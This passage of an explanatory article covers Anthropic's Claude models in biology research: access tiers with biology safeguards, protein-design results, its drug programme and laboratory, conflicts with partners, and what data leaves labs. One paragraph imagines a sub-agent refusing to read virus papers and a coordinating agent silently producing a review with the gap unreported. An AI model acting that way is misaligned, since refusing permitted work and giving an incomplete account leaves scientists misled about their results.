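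Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards, and biomedical research organisations can apply for access to Mythos. A physicist may therefore get a stronger model than a biologist whose organisation has not obtained that access.

It is not publicly known whether the Allen Institute or HHMI has access to Mythos. Most of Janelia's work on flies and fish seems unlikely to cause refusals. The Allen Institute's DNA-design task is more likely to cause them, because viruses can carry such DNA into neurons. HHMI's laboratories outside Janelia study a wide range of subjects.

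A refusal could also do more damage inside an agent than in a chat. Francis could see that Claude had declined to answer. But if one of 20 agents working on a review refused to read the papers on viruses, and the coordinating agent carried on without those papers, the scientist might not notice the gap in the polished review. A partner should ask for the final report to list every refusal, so that it could send those questions to a person or another model, although OpenAI also limits who may use GPT-Rosalind.

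### Anthropic's laboratory and its drug programme

Anthropic has already used Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in its own biology research, to design proteins to attach to 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that they found proteins that attached to 14 of the targets, including strong binders for at least six. A drug that binds tightly can work at a lower dose.

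A later model, Mythos 5.1, may be better still. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, reports that half of the 12 molecules it designed were hits, compared with a usual rate of 10% to 15%. Twelve is a small sample, but if the true rate were 15%, the chance of six or more hits would be only about 0.5%. The main uncertainty is whether the targets were easier than usual.

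These results would be useful for developing drugs, which Anthropic now intends to do. In June 2026 it announced an internal drug discovery programme that will initially focus on rare and neglected diseases, though it has not named them. It plans to do preclinical work, the research before human trials, but has not taken on the trials themselves. It also bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up that will help it build tools for drug development, reportedly for about $400 million in stock.

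In September Kauderer-Abrams confirmed that Anthropic has a laboratory for physical biology experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, describes a plan for Claude to direct robots there with limited human intervention. Anthropic does some experiments itself and gives others to outside partners. A spokesperson said the laboratory is "not for drug discovery specifically" but would not elaborate.

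The scientific case for the laboratory is that Anthropic can use experimental results to improve Claude. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* describes the plan as combining general models with feedback from experiments. If Claude proposes a protein, for example, an experiment can show whether it works. The company might also see firsthand problems like the bubbles that confused Claude at Genentech.

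However, the laboratory and the drug programme could put Anthropic in competition with its own customers. These include the drug companies Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. Two people familiar with Anthropic's work told Reuters that it faces a trust problem, because customers may worry about what it learns from them.

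Anthropic's executives say that working on neglected diseases lets the company avoid competing directly with its pharmaceutical customers, and that the programme will also teach it what models and tools the industry needs, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026). This answers the concern about competition fairly well for a large drug company, which may have little interest in a disease that affects 500 people.

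That answer is weaker for universities and nonprofit institutes, because they do much of the research on diseases that drug companies neglect. In July Anthropic (2026) invited scientists to apply for rare-disease research grants, each worth $50,000 in credits over six months. Some of those scientists may be asking Claude about the same genes that Anthropic's own programme is considering. The Allen Institute has a similar overlap through Bloom, its AI model for finding gene-therapy targets.

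Many academic scientists would be delighted if a rich company developed a treatment from their work, which might otherwise never happen, but they would be unhappy if it used their unpublished ideas without credit. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done this, but a partner would find it hard to tell if it had, because two groups often identify the same gene independently.

### What leaves the laboratory's computers

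Claude Science offers some protection because it runs on a laboratory's own computers. Anthropic writes that large or sensitive datasets "never have to leave the systems they're already on", and that the application sends Claude only the context needed for each step. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne who has used the application, told Mackenzie that this is a boon for researchers concerned about privacy, even if some computations take longer.

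In the hypothetical comparison of young and old mice, the data would probably divide like this:

| Item | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| The table of two billion entries | Stays on the laboratory's computer |
| The biologist's question | Goes to Claude |
| Column names and a few sample rows | Go to Claude, so that it can write the program |
| Error messages and summaries of results | Go to Claude, so that it can choose the next step |
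| The genes that distinguish an unusual group of cells | Go to Claude if it is to identify the group |

The last row may be the most valuable. Twenty gene names take up only one line of text, but they could be the whole discovery. The biologist can replace the animals' names with codes, but not the genes' names, because Claude needs those to identify the cells. So keeping the dataset local protects most of the data much better than it protects the ideas.

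If a laboratory runs a large job through the cloud company Modal, one of the options in Claude Science, the data for that job will leave the laboratory's computers. An agent could also print far more of a table than it needs, and the printed part might then go to Claude as context.

Neither Anthropic nor the institutes appear to have published a rule that keeps partners' unpublished data separate from Anthropic's laboratory and drug programme. As of 2025, Anthropic's standard business terms barred it from training models on customers' content. The founding partners' unpublished contracts may give them the same or stronger protection.

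A ban on training would not cover what Anthropic's staff learn in person. An engineer who spends a month with a laboratory will hear which experiments failed and which gene the researchers are excited about. Banks and law firms handle similar conflicts by keeping staff who know one client's secrets away from work for its competitors. Anthropic could likewise bar people on its drug programme from partner projects and partners' stored conversations, and let an outside auditor check the access records.

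The Allen Institute would lose less from a leak than most partners would, because it gives most of its data away. A leak would mainly matter in the months before publication, when another group could use the findings first. An HHMI laboratory that has spent five years on one question has more at stake and might reasonably keep its best idea out of Claude until it has written the paper.
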